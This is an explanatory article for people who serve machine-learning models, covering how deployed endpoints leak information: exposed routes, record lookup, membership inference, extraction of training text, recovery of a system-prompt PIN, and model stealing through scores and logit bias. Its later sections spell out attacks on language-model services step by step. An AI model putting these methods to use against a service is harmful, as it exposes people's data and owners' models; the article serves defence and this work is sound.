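Hiding a version number does not fix the flaws in that version. An Ollama server running version 0.13.5 leaks its memory whether or not it reveals the number, and an attacker can try the three requests that exploit the leak without knowing the version. Hidden versions can also sometimes be guessed. A classifier in *Fingerprinting web servers through Transformer-encoded HTTP response headers* (2024) chose among 347 combinations of web server and version from the servers' responses, with an F1 score, a combined measure of missed and false identifications,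 of 0.55 out of 1.

Still, hiding the version makes an attacker's work slower and less certain. GitLab's *Server header exposes version information* points out that attackers can catalogue sites by version and wait until somebody discovers a flaw in one of them. A server that has never revealed its version is harder to catalogue, which may give the owner a few more days to upgrade.

The objection doesn't apply to job histories, queues and system prompts, because the information itself needs protecting and closing the route protects it. It partly applies to Triton. The leaked name should have stayed private, but a server that depends on a secret name is relying on obscurity, so the proper repair includes checking who may use the memory.

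### A remedy for each route

The right remedy depends on who needs the route.

| Route | Who needs it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| History and queue | People who submitted jobs | Remove, or require a login and return only the caller's own jobs |
| Model list | Some callers | Require a login and list only models the caller may use |
| Model details and system prompts | Administrators | Bind to an internal address |
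| Running models, hardware status, metrics | Monitoring software | Bind to an internal address |
| Version | Administrators | Bind to an internal address and remove the number from headers |
| Documentation pages | Developers | Remove from the public server, or require a login |
| Creating, uploading and sending models | Administrators | Bind to an internal address and require a login |
| Errors on any route | Callers, in outline | Return a generic message |

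Many programs serve all their routes on one port, so the owner can't bind only some of them to an internal address. The whole server should then listen on an internal address, behind a gateway that forwards only a short list of routes. vLLM recommends this arrangement, and OpenVINO's *Security Considerations* advises putting Intel's model server behind a gateway that handles encryption and user authorization. A list of permitted routes is safer than a list of blocked ones because an upgrade may add routes the owner doesn't know about.

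Some details can be hidden just by changing a setting. In FastAPI, an empty `openapi_url` removes all three documentation addresses. GitLab recommends `server_tokens off` in nginx and `ServerTokens Prod` in Apache, web servers that often act as gateways.

Error messages should give callers enough detail to correct their own mistakes. For example, the lender can tell a broker that income must be a number. For unexpected errors, the reply should contain only a general message and a reference number, and the stack trace should go in an internal log under the same number. The gateway is a good place to enforce this because it covers every route, including those that vLLM's developers missed. The owner can test this by sending a harmless malformed request to each permitted route and searching the replies for file paths, memory addresses and internal names.

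## Judging what the predictions reveal about people and data

Even after the owner closes the operators' routes, the prediction route has to stay open for the service to work, so the owner still has to judge what callers can learn from the predictions. Most research on this concerns attacks on the training data, but the most obvious disclosures happen without an attack.

### Looking up people and finding out rules

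Suppose the lender lets brokers send a customer number instead of typing in 50 numbers, and the server looks up the customer's record and returns the probability of default. Anyone who can call this endpoint can then enter a neighbour's customer number and get the neighbour's probability of default. If customer numbers run in sequence, a short script can collect a prediction for every customer. If the endpoint took email addresses instead, it would also reveal who has an account with the lender, because it would return a probability for customers and "no such customer" for everyone else.

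In the original design, callers had to know a person's 50 numbers before they could get a prediction about that person. The lender should keep that design for callers who haven't logged in and never look up records for them. For callers who have logged in, it should check each customer number against the caller's permissions, since a broker with a valid login may have no legitimate reason to see predictions about another broker's customers.

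Callers can also use invented people to find out business rules. Say the lender automatically declines applicants whose existing debts exceed a secret limit somewhere between 0 and 10,000 euros. A caller invents an otherwise flawless applicant with debts of 5,000 euros. If the answer is "approve", the limit is higher, and the next applicant has debts of 7,500 euros. Each query halves the remaining range, so after ten queries the caller knows the limit to within

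$$\frac{10{,}000}{2^{10}} \approx 9.8 \text{ euros.}$$

Ten queries look like ordinary use, so a rate limit won't prevent this. Hiding the probability won't either, because the caller needs only "approve" or "decline". If the lender also explains its decisions, a reply such as "you would qualify with 200 euros less debt" gives the limit away in one query. An owner who can't afford to have the rule known shouldn't offer its decisions to anonymous callers. (Someone who repeats the search for every feature is well on the way to copying the model.)

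### How membership inference works

Membership inference tests whether a record the caller already has was in the model's training data. It relies on overfitting. A model usually fits its training records somewhat better than new records from the same population, so its predictions tend to be more confident for the training records.

The simplest membership test is to send the record to the model and treat high confidence as a sign that the record was in the training data. This produces many false positives, because some records are easy to predict. A borrower with a high income and no debts will get a confident prediction from any reasonably accurate model, even if its training data didn't include that borrower.

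In 2017 Shokri and colleagues introduced shadow models, which are imitations of the target that the attacker trains on similar data. The attacker knows which records went into each imitation, and can use them to learn how a model's outputs differ between training records and other records. By 2021 researchers had developed attacks that needed only the final label. In one approach, the attacker measures how much a record must be altered before its label changes, since training records tend to need larger changes. Withholding confidence scores therefore makes membership inference harder but doesn't stop it.

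In 2022 Carlini and colleagues published the likelihood-ratio attack, known as LiRA, which is still the usual benchmark. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, describe how it works:

1. The attacker trains many shadow models, half of them with the candidate record and half without it.
2. For each shadow model, the attacker takes the confidence $p$ in the record's true answer and converts it to $\phi = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. This undoes the sigmoid function, so for a classifier like the lender's it recovers the raw score, apart from the sign.
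3. The converted scores form two bell curves, one for models that saw the record and one for models that didn't.
4. The attacker sends the record to the real endpoint and calculates how much better the result fits the first curve than the second:

$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\phi_{\text{obs}};\, \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(\phi_{\text{obs}};\, \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}$$

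5. If the ratio exceeds a threshold, the attacker concludes that the record was in the training data.

Suppose a past borrower repaid a loan, and the lender's endpoint gives that borrower a 98% chance of repaying, which converts to a score of about 3.9. If shadow models trained on the borrower's record average 4.0 and those trained without it average 3.0, both with a standard deviation of 0.5, that score is nearly five times as likely from a model trained on the record. A record that is easy to predict raises both averages, so its high score alone no longer leads to the false conclusion that it was in the training data.

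### How much a positive result proves

A ratio of five sounds like good evidence, but its value depends on how likely membership was beforehand. Let $\pi$ be that prior probability. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attack detects, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. The chance that a flagged person really is a member is then

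$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

Suppose an attack detects 1% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and a stranger tries it on 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 once had a loan from the lender. It flags 10 borrowers and 99 other people, so a flagged person has only about a 9% chance of having been a borrower. But if an ex-husband already thinks there's a 50% chance that his former wife had a loan, and the attack flags her, the probability rises to about 91%.

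Average accuracy is a poor guide to this risk. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that use the explanations a service gives with its predictions, points out that an attack can identify 1% of training records with high confidence and guess at the rest. Such an attack would be right 50.25% of the time in a balanced test, which looks harmless even though it exposes the people in those records. Researchers therefore report how many training records an attack detects at a fixed, low false-positive rate.

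### What the attack achieves against classifiers

Jebreel and Sánchez ran LiRA with 256 shadow models against classifiers trained in different ways. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and Purchase-100 contains 197,324 shopping records with 600 features each. The loss ratio in the table is the model's average error on new records divided by its error on training records.

| Data and training | Loss ratio | Accuracy on new records | Members detected at 0.1% false positives |
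|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original set-up | 71.0 | 93.6% | 10.3% |
| CIFAR-10, with measures against overfitting | 1.88 | 94.1% | 2.7% |
| CIFAR-10, the same, starting from a pre-trained model | 1.36 | 97.0% | 0.5% |
| Purchase-100, original set-up | 1.70 | 94.9% | 4.5% |
| Purchase-100, with measures against overfitting | 1.22 | 93.2% | 0.8% |

Standard measures against overfitting, such as varying the training images and switching off random parts of the network during training, cut detection on CIFAR-10 by almost three quarters and slightly improved the model's accuracy. With a 1% prior, a positive result would be right about 51% of the time against the original model and 5% of the time against the most protected one.

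Jebreel and Sánchez suggest using the loss ratio to monitor risk without running an attack. It takes minutes to calculate, so every owner should calculate it, but a low value doesn't prove that a model is safe. The original Purchase-100 model had a lower loss ratio than the improved CIFAR-10 model, 1.70 against 1.88, yet it revealed more members of its training data. Purchase-100's shopping records are also much closer to the lender's data than CIFAR-10's photographs are.

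The detection rates in the table are for an attacker who can set the threshold using the target's own training data, which an outsider can't do. Such an attacker achieved perfect precision at a much stricter threshold, meant to allow one false positive in 100,000. When Jebreel and Sánchez set the threshold from shadow models alone, precision against the improved CIFAR-10 model averaged about 67% at a 1% prior, with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points. An attacker could therefore hardly know whether a particular set of accusations was almost entirely correct or mostly wrong.

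### Whether these attacks matter in practice

*Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) argues that membership inference is a weak threat. It examines 13 attacks in 61 combinations of attack and dataset. In 27 of the 37 combinations with enough information to compare, the target model's accuracy was more than ten percentage points higher on its training data than on new data. Only 16 of the 61 combinations were reliable, meaning the attack had at least 95% precision when the prior probability that a record was in the training data was 10%. No attack was reliable on a well-trained, competitive model and also took little compute.

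Their standard is demanding. By the precision formula, an attack reaches 95% at a 10% prior only if it flags members at 171 times the rate of non-members. That seems right for a stranger searching a whole population, but it's too strict for the ex-husband, who starts from 50% and may not need proof. Even so, he will usually learn nothing from an attack that detects 1% of members.

They also classify an attack as resource-intensive if it needs two or more extra models. That makes sense for a large neural network, but anyone with a laptop can train hundreds of classifiers with 51 numbers each. Getting suitable training data would be harder.

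Jebreel and colleagues raise another objection, which they call the membership paradox. If the training data cover only part of a population, a match might belong to somebody else with the same known details, and if they cover everybody, membership reveals nothing new. The objection is strong against attempts to learn a hidden detail in a person's record, but weaker where membership is itself the secret, as with a clinic that trains only on patients with HIV, or the lender that trains only on past borrowers. Few people share the same 50 financial numbers, so a match on all of them probably belongs to the right person, though few attackers know all 50.

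Membership inference should be a minor worry for a small model trained on a great many records, as the lender's is, because one borrower barely changes the weights. Sceptics have a weaker case for dismissing the risk when the model is large, the dataset is small or the person is unusual. Attacks are also still improving. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) reports a gain of over 25% in true positives at low false-positive rates.

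### Differential privacy and its cost

Reducing overfitting lowers the risk without guaranteeing anything. Differential privacy gives a guarantee. A training method $M$ has $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

Under $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy, adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of $e^\varepsilon$, apart from a tiny allowance $\delta$. The usual method limits how much each record can change the model in a training step and then adds random noise.

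The definition also limits membership inference, because no attack can have a true-positive rate above $e^\varepsilon$ times its false-positive rate, plus $\delta$. If we ignore $\delta$, a positive result at $\varepsilon = 1$ can raise a 1% prior probability of membership to at most 2.7%, and a 50% prior to at most 73%. At $\varepsilon = 8$, the guarantee allows the 1% to rise to 97%. Real attacks fall well short of that limit, but an owner who advertises "differential privacy" at $\varepsilon = 8$ is promising little. Jebreel and Sánchez treat $\varepsilon$ values up to 1 as meaningful.

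The noise reduces accuracy. In 2022 De and colleagues at DeepMind reached 81.4% on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 8$ without extra data, a record at the time. The ordinary model in the table above reached 93.6%, but the networks differ, so the 12-point gap is only a rough guide to the noise's effect. A classifier with 51 numbers and plenty of training data should lose far less accuracy. Jebreel and colleagues warn that even a 1% drop can have serious consequences in healthcare, and they prefer to remove or alter the unusual records that are easiest to single out.

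Differential privacy protects people from the effects of having their data used in training. It doesn't prevent record lookup or the search for the debt limit, because neither depends on whose data was used.

### What model inversion reconstructs

Model inversion became well known through a 2015 paper by Fredrikson and colleagues, who attacked a face-recognition model that returned a confidence score for each name. They started from a blank image and kept adjusting it to raise the score for one name, which produced a blurred but often recognizable face.

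The method worked because each class in that model represented a single person. It reconstructs an input that is typical of a class, which is rarely a copy of a training record. On the lender's classifier, it would produce an exaggerated defaulter with huge debts and no income, but wouldn't reveal any borrower's actual details.

In another form of inversion, the attacker fills in a missing detail about a known person. An attacker who has copied the lender's 51 numbers, and knows an applicant's predicted probability and every feature except income, can estimate the income. The raw score is a sum, so the attacker can subtract the other 49 contributions and the constant from it, then divide by the weight for income. If each extra 1,000 euros of income lowers the raw score by 0.02, a probability rounded to 0.17 narrows the income to a range of about 3,500 euros.

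This attack works equally well whether or not the applicant was in the training data, so neither differential privacy nor less overfitting would help. But the attacker needs the applicant's own score, which is another reason not to return it to anyone who enters a customer number. An owner who tests for this kind of leak should also check how well someone could guess the income without the model, since people with large mortgages tend to have high incomes.

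### Membership inference against language models

For some years, published membership-inference attacks on language models looked much stronger than they were. One popular test used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after 2023 as non-members, but articles from different years use different words. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that a classifier that only counted words, without using the language model, detected 94.7% of the members at a 5% false-positive rate.

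Wang and colleagues built a fairer test from the Pythia models, whose developers published the shuffled order of the training data. Using each model as it was at step 97,000, they compared passages it had been trained on before that step (members) with passages that came later (non-members). Both sets come from the same mixture, so an attack can separate them only by using the model. Six known attacks on models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters had areas under the curve (AUC) ranging from 0.487 to 0.513. AUC here is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so guessing would give 0.5.

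An attack that takes much more compute does better. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained over 4,000 models to run LiRA on models with up to a billion parameters. The AUC stayed below 0.7 as long as the target model was trained on each text only once. When they trained a small model on half the data twice, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744.

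Repetition is common in fine-tuning, where an owner trains an existing model further on its own smaller dataset, as the software company might do with its support tickets. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) describes an attack that compares a fine-tuned model with its public base model. The attack looks at the places in a text where the fine-tuned model's first guess for the next token is wrong. If fine-tuning has still raised the probability of the right token at most of these places, the text was probably in the fine-tuning data.

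Against Llama-2 fine-tuned on news articles, the attack detected 99.0% of members at a 1% false-positive rate when fine-tuning updated all the model's weights. It detected 17.6% when fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the others unchanged. For GPT-2, it detected 82.6% with full fine-tuning and 1.5% with LoRA. Even at 99.0% detection, only half of the positive results are correct if 1% of the records tested are members.

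The attack requires log-probabilities from the fine-tuned model and access to its base model or something similar. The base model seems to matter a great deal. *JUMP* (Jun and No, 2026) reports AUCs of 0.90 and 0.94 for attacks on two fine-tuned diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens at once, but only 0.61 and 0.64 without the base model for comparison. An owner who fine-tunes a well-known public model should assume that attackers also have that public model.

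### Getting training text out

Extraction means getting a language model to write out text from its training data. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) recounts how GPT-2 reproduced people's contact details this way. Extraction is more likely with duplicated passages, rare sequences, larger models and longer prompts. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that language models memorize 0.1% to 10% of their training sequences.

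Commercial safeguards reduce extraction but haven't eliminated it. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial services in August and September 2025, with access only to the text the services returned. The best run for each service recovered between 4.0% and 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book, in two cases without bypassing any safeguards. Most of their experiments with other books recovered 10% or less. A famous novel appears on the web in many copies and excerpts, so these results are weak evidence about whether a model would reveal a customer's phone number that appears once in a support ticket.

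Ordinary users see much less training text than attackers do. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested three open models with everyday sentences and with attack prompts that copied the start of a training document. With the attack prompts, 0.14% to 0.52% of outputs matched a training document in full for at least 50 tokens, compared with at most 0.03% with everyday sentences. With no prompt, most models reproduced about as much training text as they did with the attack prompts, but it was mainly licences, code and templates.

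Reproducing a passage doesn't prove memorization, because a capable model can complete a predictable sentence it has never seen. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 2 32B the beginnings of Wikipedia passages. The model reproduced the next 10 tokens for 7.5% of passages from its training data and for 1.8% of passages it couldn't have seen, so about 24% of the apparent extractions were probably false.

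Their remedy is one the software company could use on its own model. Before fine-tuning, it sets aside some tickets at random. Afterwards it gives the model the beginning of each ticket and calculates how probable the true ending is. For a ticket from the training data, let $k$ be the number of the $N$ set-aside tickets whose endings score at least as high. Then

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1+k}{N+1}$$

A small value is evidence that the model memorized the ticket. With 999 tickets set aside, the smallest possible value is 0.001. A large value doesn't rule out memorization, since a different prompt might still reveal it.

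Memorized text can also be too improbable for anyone to extract in practice. Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026), in *Beyond Indistinguishability*, measure the number of attempts an attacker would need. For each token of the protected text, they look up its rank $r_t$ among the model's candidates. Even with ideal settings, the chance of drawing a token of rank $r_t$ is at most $1/r_t$, so the chance of drawing the whole text in one attempt is at most

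$$\prod_{t=1}^{l} \frac{1}{r_t}$$

If the five tokens of a phone number rank 1, 1, 2, 1 and 4, the limit is 1/8, and an attacker with ideal settings would need about eight attempts. This is a worst case, because a real attacker doesn't know the ranks. Liu and colleagues ran open models on their own machines, so their results don't measure live services.

A model can pass a membership test and still fail an extraction test. Membership inference depends on how much training raised a text's probability, and extraction on how high that probability ended up. A form letter may be easy to extract even though training on one more copy did not change its probability, while a random code may become a million times more likely and still be practically impossible to guess. For the same reason, differential privacy does not fully prevent extraction. In tests on GPT-2, it reduced extraction, but stricter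 values of $\varepsilon$ brought only limited further gains.

Other defences reduced extraction more. Without them, 20% of the sequences from a set of book texts could be extracted from Llama-3.1-8B within about 4 billion attempts ($2^{32}$). Training the model to follow instructions, and then specifically against copying, reduced this to 0.4%. Limiting what the API returned reduced it further to 0.03%.

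### Secrets in the context

A language model can also leak its context, which is all the text it is currently processing, including the system prompt. Owners sometimes put passwords or other people's records there, along with an instruction to keep them secret.

*LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* (Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues, November 2026) showed that a model's answers on an unrelated subject can carry traces of a secret in its system prompt. The researchers put a four-digit PIN in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B, told the model not to reveal it, and asked for ten random even numbers. They discarded any list that contained the PIN, its digits in another order, or a number that differed from it in one digit.

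The PIN still shifts the probabilities of the other numbers a little. To exploit this, the attacker runs a copy of the model, inserts one candidate PIN after another into the prompt, and calculates how probable the observed lists would be under each. One list isn't enough to find the PIN among all 10,000 possibilities. With about 20 lists, Bhardwaj and colleagues recovered 24 of 50 new PINs exactly, while a random guess would be right once in 10,000 tries. For 36 of the 50, the right PIN was among the top five candidates.

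The attack works only if the observer can compute probabilities under the same model and knows the prompt's wording at least roughly. Observers can compute these probabilities for an open-weight model such as Qwen3-8B, but not for the software company's OpenAI model. The method also worked poorly on two other models, recovering one of six PINs from Phi-3.5-Mini and none of six from OLMo-2-7B. The experiments didn't cover long passwords or ordinary prose.

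In the same experiments, some outputs contained the PIN itself, which an attacker could read whether or not they had the model. Despite the instruction, it appeared in about 2% of the unfiltered lists of even numbers and about 56% of the outputs when the model was asked for made-up API identifiers. Stricter instructions made the hidden traces fainter but did not remove them, so the owner should keep secrets out of the context altogether. If a chat model has to look up an order, the surrounding program can hold the password, check the customer's permissions and pass the model only that customer's order.

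### Questions to settle before making predictions public

An owner can work through these questions in order. The first two can rule out anonymous access on their own.

1. Does the server add information about a person that the caller didn't send? If it does, callers need a login and permission for that person's record.
2. Would it do damage if callers worked out the decision rule almost exactly? They can, so the owner must either accept this or keep the decisions private.
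3. Could it hurt someone to be identified as part of the training data? For traffic signs the answer is no. For patients or borrowers it may be yes, and the owner should check the loss ratio, run LiRA at a low false-positive rate, and consider differential privacy if the attack finds more than a handful of people.
4. Has anyone fine-tuned the language model on private text? If so, it should stay private until the comparison with set-aside records shows no memorized personal details, or the owner has removed those details and trained it again.
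5. Would the owner be content to publish everything in the model's context? Anything else belongs in the surrounding program, where the model can't read it.

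## Deciding which scores to return with a prediction

An owner who publishes predictions also has to choose what each response contains. The lender could send a broker only "approve" or "decline". It could add the 0.17, or a breakdown of how each of the 50 numbers affected the result. The software company could let callers request log-probabilities or make chosen tokens more likely. Scores make membership inference easier, but they are most useful to someone who wants to copy the model, because each exact score gives them an equation whose unknowns are the model's parameters.

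### Solving for the weights

A logistic regression with two features might have weights of 1.2 and −0.8 and a constant of 0.5. Someone who wants to copy the model but doesn't know these numbers can send it three invented inputs and convert each returned probability $p$ back to a raw score with $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.

| Input | Returned probability | Raw score | What the raw score equals |
|---|---|---|---|
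| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 | The constant |
| (1, 0) | 0.8455 | 1.7 | The constant plus the first weight |
| (0, 1) | 0.4256 | −0.3 | The constant plus the second weight |

Subtracting the constant from the other two raw scores gives the weights, 1.2 and −0.8.

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues pointed out in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) that a logistic regression with $d$ features has $d+1$ unknowns, so $d+1$ exact scores are enough to find them all. For the lender's classifier that means 51 queries, which a copier could send in one batch. Almost any 51 different applicants will do, so the copier can invent ones that look like ordinary customers. The number of queries needed doesn't depend on how much data the model was trained on.

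In 2016, companies such as Amazon and BigML let customers upload data, train a model and get predictions from it over the internet. Tramèr and colleagues trained models in their own accounts on both services, then copied them through the ordinary prediction interface.

| Service | Model | Data | Queries | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 |
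| Amazon | Logistic regression | Adult income records | 1,485 | 149 |
| BigML | Decision tree | German credit records | 1,150 | 631 |
| BigML | Decision tree | Steak survey | 4,013 | 2,088 |

Every copy agreed with its original on all the inputs tested, and the two Amazon copies cost 7 and 15 cents. Copying the digits model took 650 queries because it had ten classes with 65 unknowns each. Copying the income model took extra queries because Amazon had sorted its numerical features into ranges, and the copier first had to find where each range ended.

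Copying a decision tree takes a different method, because it has no weights to solve for. A tree puts each input through a series of tests until it reaches an end point, which has its own label and confidence score. Because the score helps identify the end point, a copier can change one feature until the score changes, which reveals the threshold of one test. BigML made this easier by accepting inputs with missing features and revealing which feature the tree would have tested next. On one tree built from tax data, using incomplete inputs cut the number of queries from 101,057 to 29,609. An owner who has no use for incomplete inputs should therefore reject them.

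Copying a model can also make it easier to reconstruct the faces of people it was trained on. The 2015 face-reconstruction attack would have taken about 800,000 queries to the original model for all 40 people. Tramèr and colleagues copied the model with 41,216 queries, then reconstructed the faces from the copy on their own computer, where the model's owner could not see or limit the attack. The images looked the same as those made with the original.

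### Rounding the score or leaving it out

If the two-feature model rounds its probabilities to two decimals, the copier sees 0.62, 0.85 and 0.43, and calculates weights of about 1.25 and −0.77. With one decimal, the copier sees 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4, and calculates weights of about 0.98 and −0.81. This second copy is poor, but both weights have the correct sign, and it would still rank many applicants correctly.

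Tramèr and colleagues tested rounding the scores on larger models. Rounding to four or five decimals had no effect on the attack, and BigML was already rounding to five. Rounding to two or three made the copies worse, but they were still much better than copies made from labels alone with the same number of queries.

A patient copier can undo most of the rounding. Suppose the two-feature model returns one decimal. With the second feature at zero, the copier raises the first until the answer changes from 0.6 to 0.7. At that point the true probability is 0.65, whatever the model displays. The change comes when the feature is about 0.099, and the next one, from 0.7 to 0.8, comes at about 0.499. The raw scores for probabilities of 0.65 and 0.75 differ by 0.480, so the weight is

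$$\frac{0.480}{0.499 - 0.099} = 1.20$$

The halving method that finds the lender's secret debt limit can also find each change to three decimals in about ten queries. Rounding therefore slows accurate copying but doesn't prevent it.

Much the same is true of removing the score. If the model approves whenever the raw score is above zero, its answer changes at −0.417 for the first feature (with the second at zero) and at 0.625 for the second (with the first at zero). A copier can work out from these two points that the weights are 2.4 and −1.6 times the constant. The copier can't reproduce the probabilities without knowing the constant, but a model with weights of 2.4 and −1.6 and a constant of 1 makes the same decisions as the original.

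The copier would need 50 such points for the lender's 50 features. At about 20 queries each, that is about 1,000 queries instead of 51. The measured figures are similar. Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average to copy simple two-class models when they had exact scores. With only labels, their best shortcut needed 827 queries on average to reach over 99% agreement, and an older method that locates the boundary precisely needed about 2,050. Copying models with several classes took about 100 times as many queries without scores as with them.

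Hiding the score is worth doing only if the owner also limits how many queries each caller can make. A stranger limited to 100 queries could copy the classifier from exact scores but not from labels. But a broker who legitimately sends 200 applications a day would reach 1,000 queries within a week.

Explanations can undo all these precautions. Suppose the two-feature model also returns each feature's contribution to the raw score. For the input (2, 1), the contributions are 2.4 and −0.8. A caller can divide each contribution by its feature value to get both weights from a single response, then use the probability to work out the constant. A lender can explain a refusal by naming the main reasons, such as high existing debts, without attaching numbers.

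Differential privacy doesn't hide a model's weights. Tramèr and colleagues give the extreme example of a training method that ignores its data and sets every weight to zero. The method is perfectly private, but anyone can still copy the resulting model.

### The softmax bottleneck

Nobody can copy a language model with billions of parameters by solving equations like these. Its last step, however, is almost as simple as the lender's classifier. After processing the text so far, the model has a list of numbers called the hidden vector, $\mathbf{h}$. It multiplies this vector by a fixed table of weights $W$, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary, to get all the logits at once:

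$$\mathbf{z} = W\mathbf{h}$$

The length of the hidden vector, called the model's hidden dimension or width, is far smaller than the vocabulary. This mismatch is known as the softmax bottleneck. For example, a model might have 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary and a hidden dimension of 4,096.

To see why the mismatch matters, suppose a model has four tokens and a hidden dimension of two, and the rows of $W$ are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1).

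| Prompt | Hidden vector | Logits |
|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 2) | 1, 2, 3, −1 |
| Second | (3, 1) | 3, 1, 4, 2 |
| Third | (2, −1) | 2, −1, 1, 3 |

The third list of logits is the second minus the first. A fourth prompt would also give a combination of the first two lists, because every hidden vector is a combination of (1, 2) and (3, 1). The caller never sees the hidden vectors, but can tell from the logits that only two of the lists are independent. The number of independent lists is the rank of the table of logits, and it equals the hidden dimension as long as the prompts are varied enough.

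With real models, small rounding errors make every list look slightly independent of the others. Researchers therefore calculate the table's singular values, which measure how much each independent direction contributes, and look for the point where they suddenly become tiny. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, the drop comes almost exactly at the 2,048th value. The method works equally well with log-probabilities, which differ from the logits by one number per prompt. Subtracting each list's average from its entries removes that difference.

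### Two attacks in 2024 and how the providers reacted

Two teams independently discovered that this worked on commercial models. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) reported it in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, and Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*.

Their first problem was to get full lists of logits, because no provider returned 100,000 scores. OpenAI returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens. But it also accepted a logit bias, which is a number the caller adds to a chosen token's logit to make that token more or less likely. A caller could give four unlikely tokens a large bias $B$, which lifted them into the top five beside the usual favourite $r$. If $y$ stands for the log-probabilities in that response, the true gap between token $i$ and the favourite is

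$$z_i - z_r = y_i - y_r - B$$

Repeating this for four new tokens at a time recovers all 100,000 logits for one prompt in 25,000 calls.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues found that the hidden dimension is 1,024 in OpenAI's ada model and 2,048 in babbage. They recovered all of $W$ for both models for under $20, except that the columns were mixed together in a way the attack can't undo. They also found the hidden dimensions of two GPT-3.5 models. OpenAI confirmed the numbers but asked them not to publish the GPT-3.5 ones.

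Finlayson and colleagues published an estimate for a GPT-3.5 model. Their singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650, but they settled on 4,096 because designers usually choose powers of two and faulty responses can only push the measurement up. That is a reasonable guess, but it is more than 500 below the measurement. They also suggested about 7 billion active parameters, based on the typical shape of such models, which is a weaker estimate still.

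OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues discuss several ways to do this:

- Removing the logit bias stops the attack, but some developers use it to steer or restrict what a model writes.
- A block-list of forbidden tokens supports some of those uses and still stops the attack.
- Refusing requests that combine a bias with log-probabilities makes the attack about ten times as expensive.
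- Adding noise to the logits can work, at some cost to honest users.

Hiding the log-probabilities while keeping the bias doesn't stop callers from recovering logits. A caller can raise one token's bias until the model picks that token. The bias needed equals the gap between that token's logit and the top token's, much as a caller can find the point where the lender's label changes. The best variant took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when log-probabilities were available.

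### What the main providers return now

Liu and colleagues compared the main interfaces in April 2026, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* gives the rules for that family of models.

| Service | Log-probabilities | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Claude | None | Liu and colleagues |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | None | Liu and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | None | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning switched off | OpenAI |
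| Azure OpenAI | 5 most likely tokens | Liu and colleagues |
| OpenAI GPT-4 | 20 most likely tokens | Liu and colleagues |
| Google Gemini | 20 most likely tokens | Liu and colleagues |

OpenAI's interface still has an option to request log-probabilities, but developers have to remove it from requests to GPT-6 Astra. The same is true of temperature, a setting that can flatten the probabilities so that unlikely tokens turn up more often.

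It is harder to establish which providers still accept a logit bias. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer who tried each option on a GPT-5 chat model reported that it accepted a bias but not log-probabilities, though this was one person's test of one older model. An owner who depends on a provider's restrictions should run the same test on the exact model they use, because models in the same family can differ.

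These restrictions don't protect people who run their own models. Common server programs such as vLLM and llama.cpp accept token biases, so the owner has to remove the option at the gateway.

### Estimating a model's size from one score per token

In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what a caller can still learn without a logit bias or a list of top scores. Their attack, NightVision, uses only response times and the log-probability of each token the model writes. They argue that most commercial interfaces today offer this level of access. The table above suggests otherwise, since some providers return far more than one score and others return none.

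NightVision first estimates the hidden dimension:

1. The attacker looks for prompts after which the model spreads its probability over a great many tokens. Strange mixtures of Braille, emoji, mathematical symbols and various alphabets work well.
2. The attacker sends each prompt up to a million times at a temperature of 2 and records the token that comes back and its log-probability.
3. Different prompts produce different tokens, so the resulting table is full of gaps. The attacker drops prompts and tokens until every remaining token has a score under every remaining prompt.
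4. The attacker looks for the drop in the complete table, as in the 2024 attacks, and rounds the result to a multiple of 128.

The last table needs more tokens than the hidden dimension, and this is why the attack takes so many samples.

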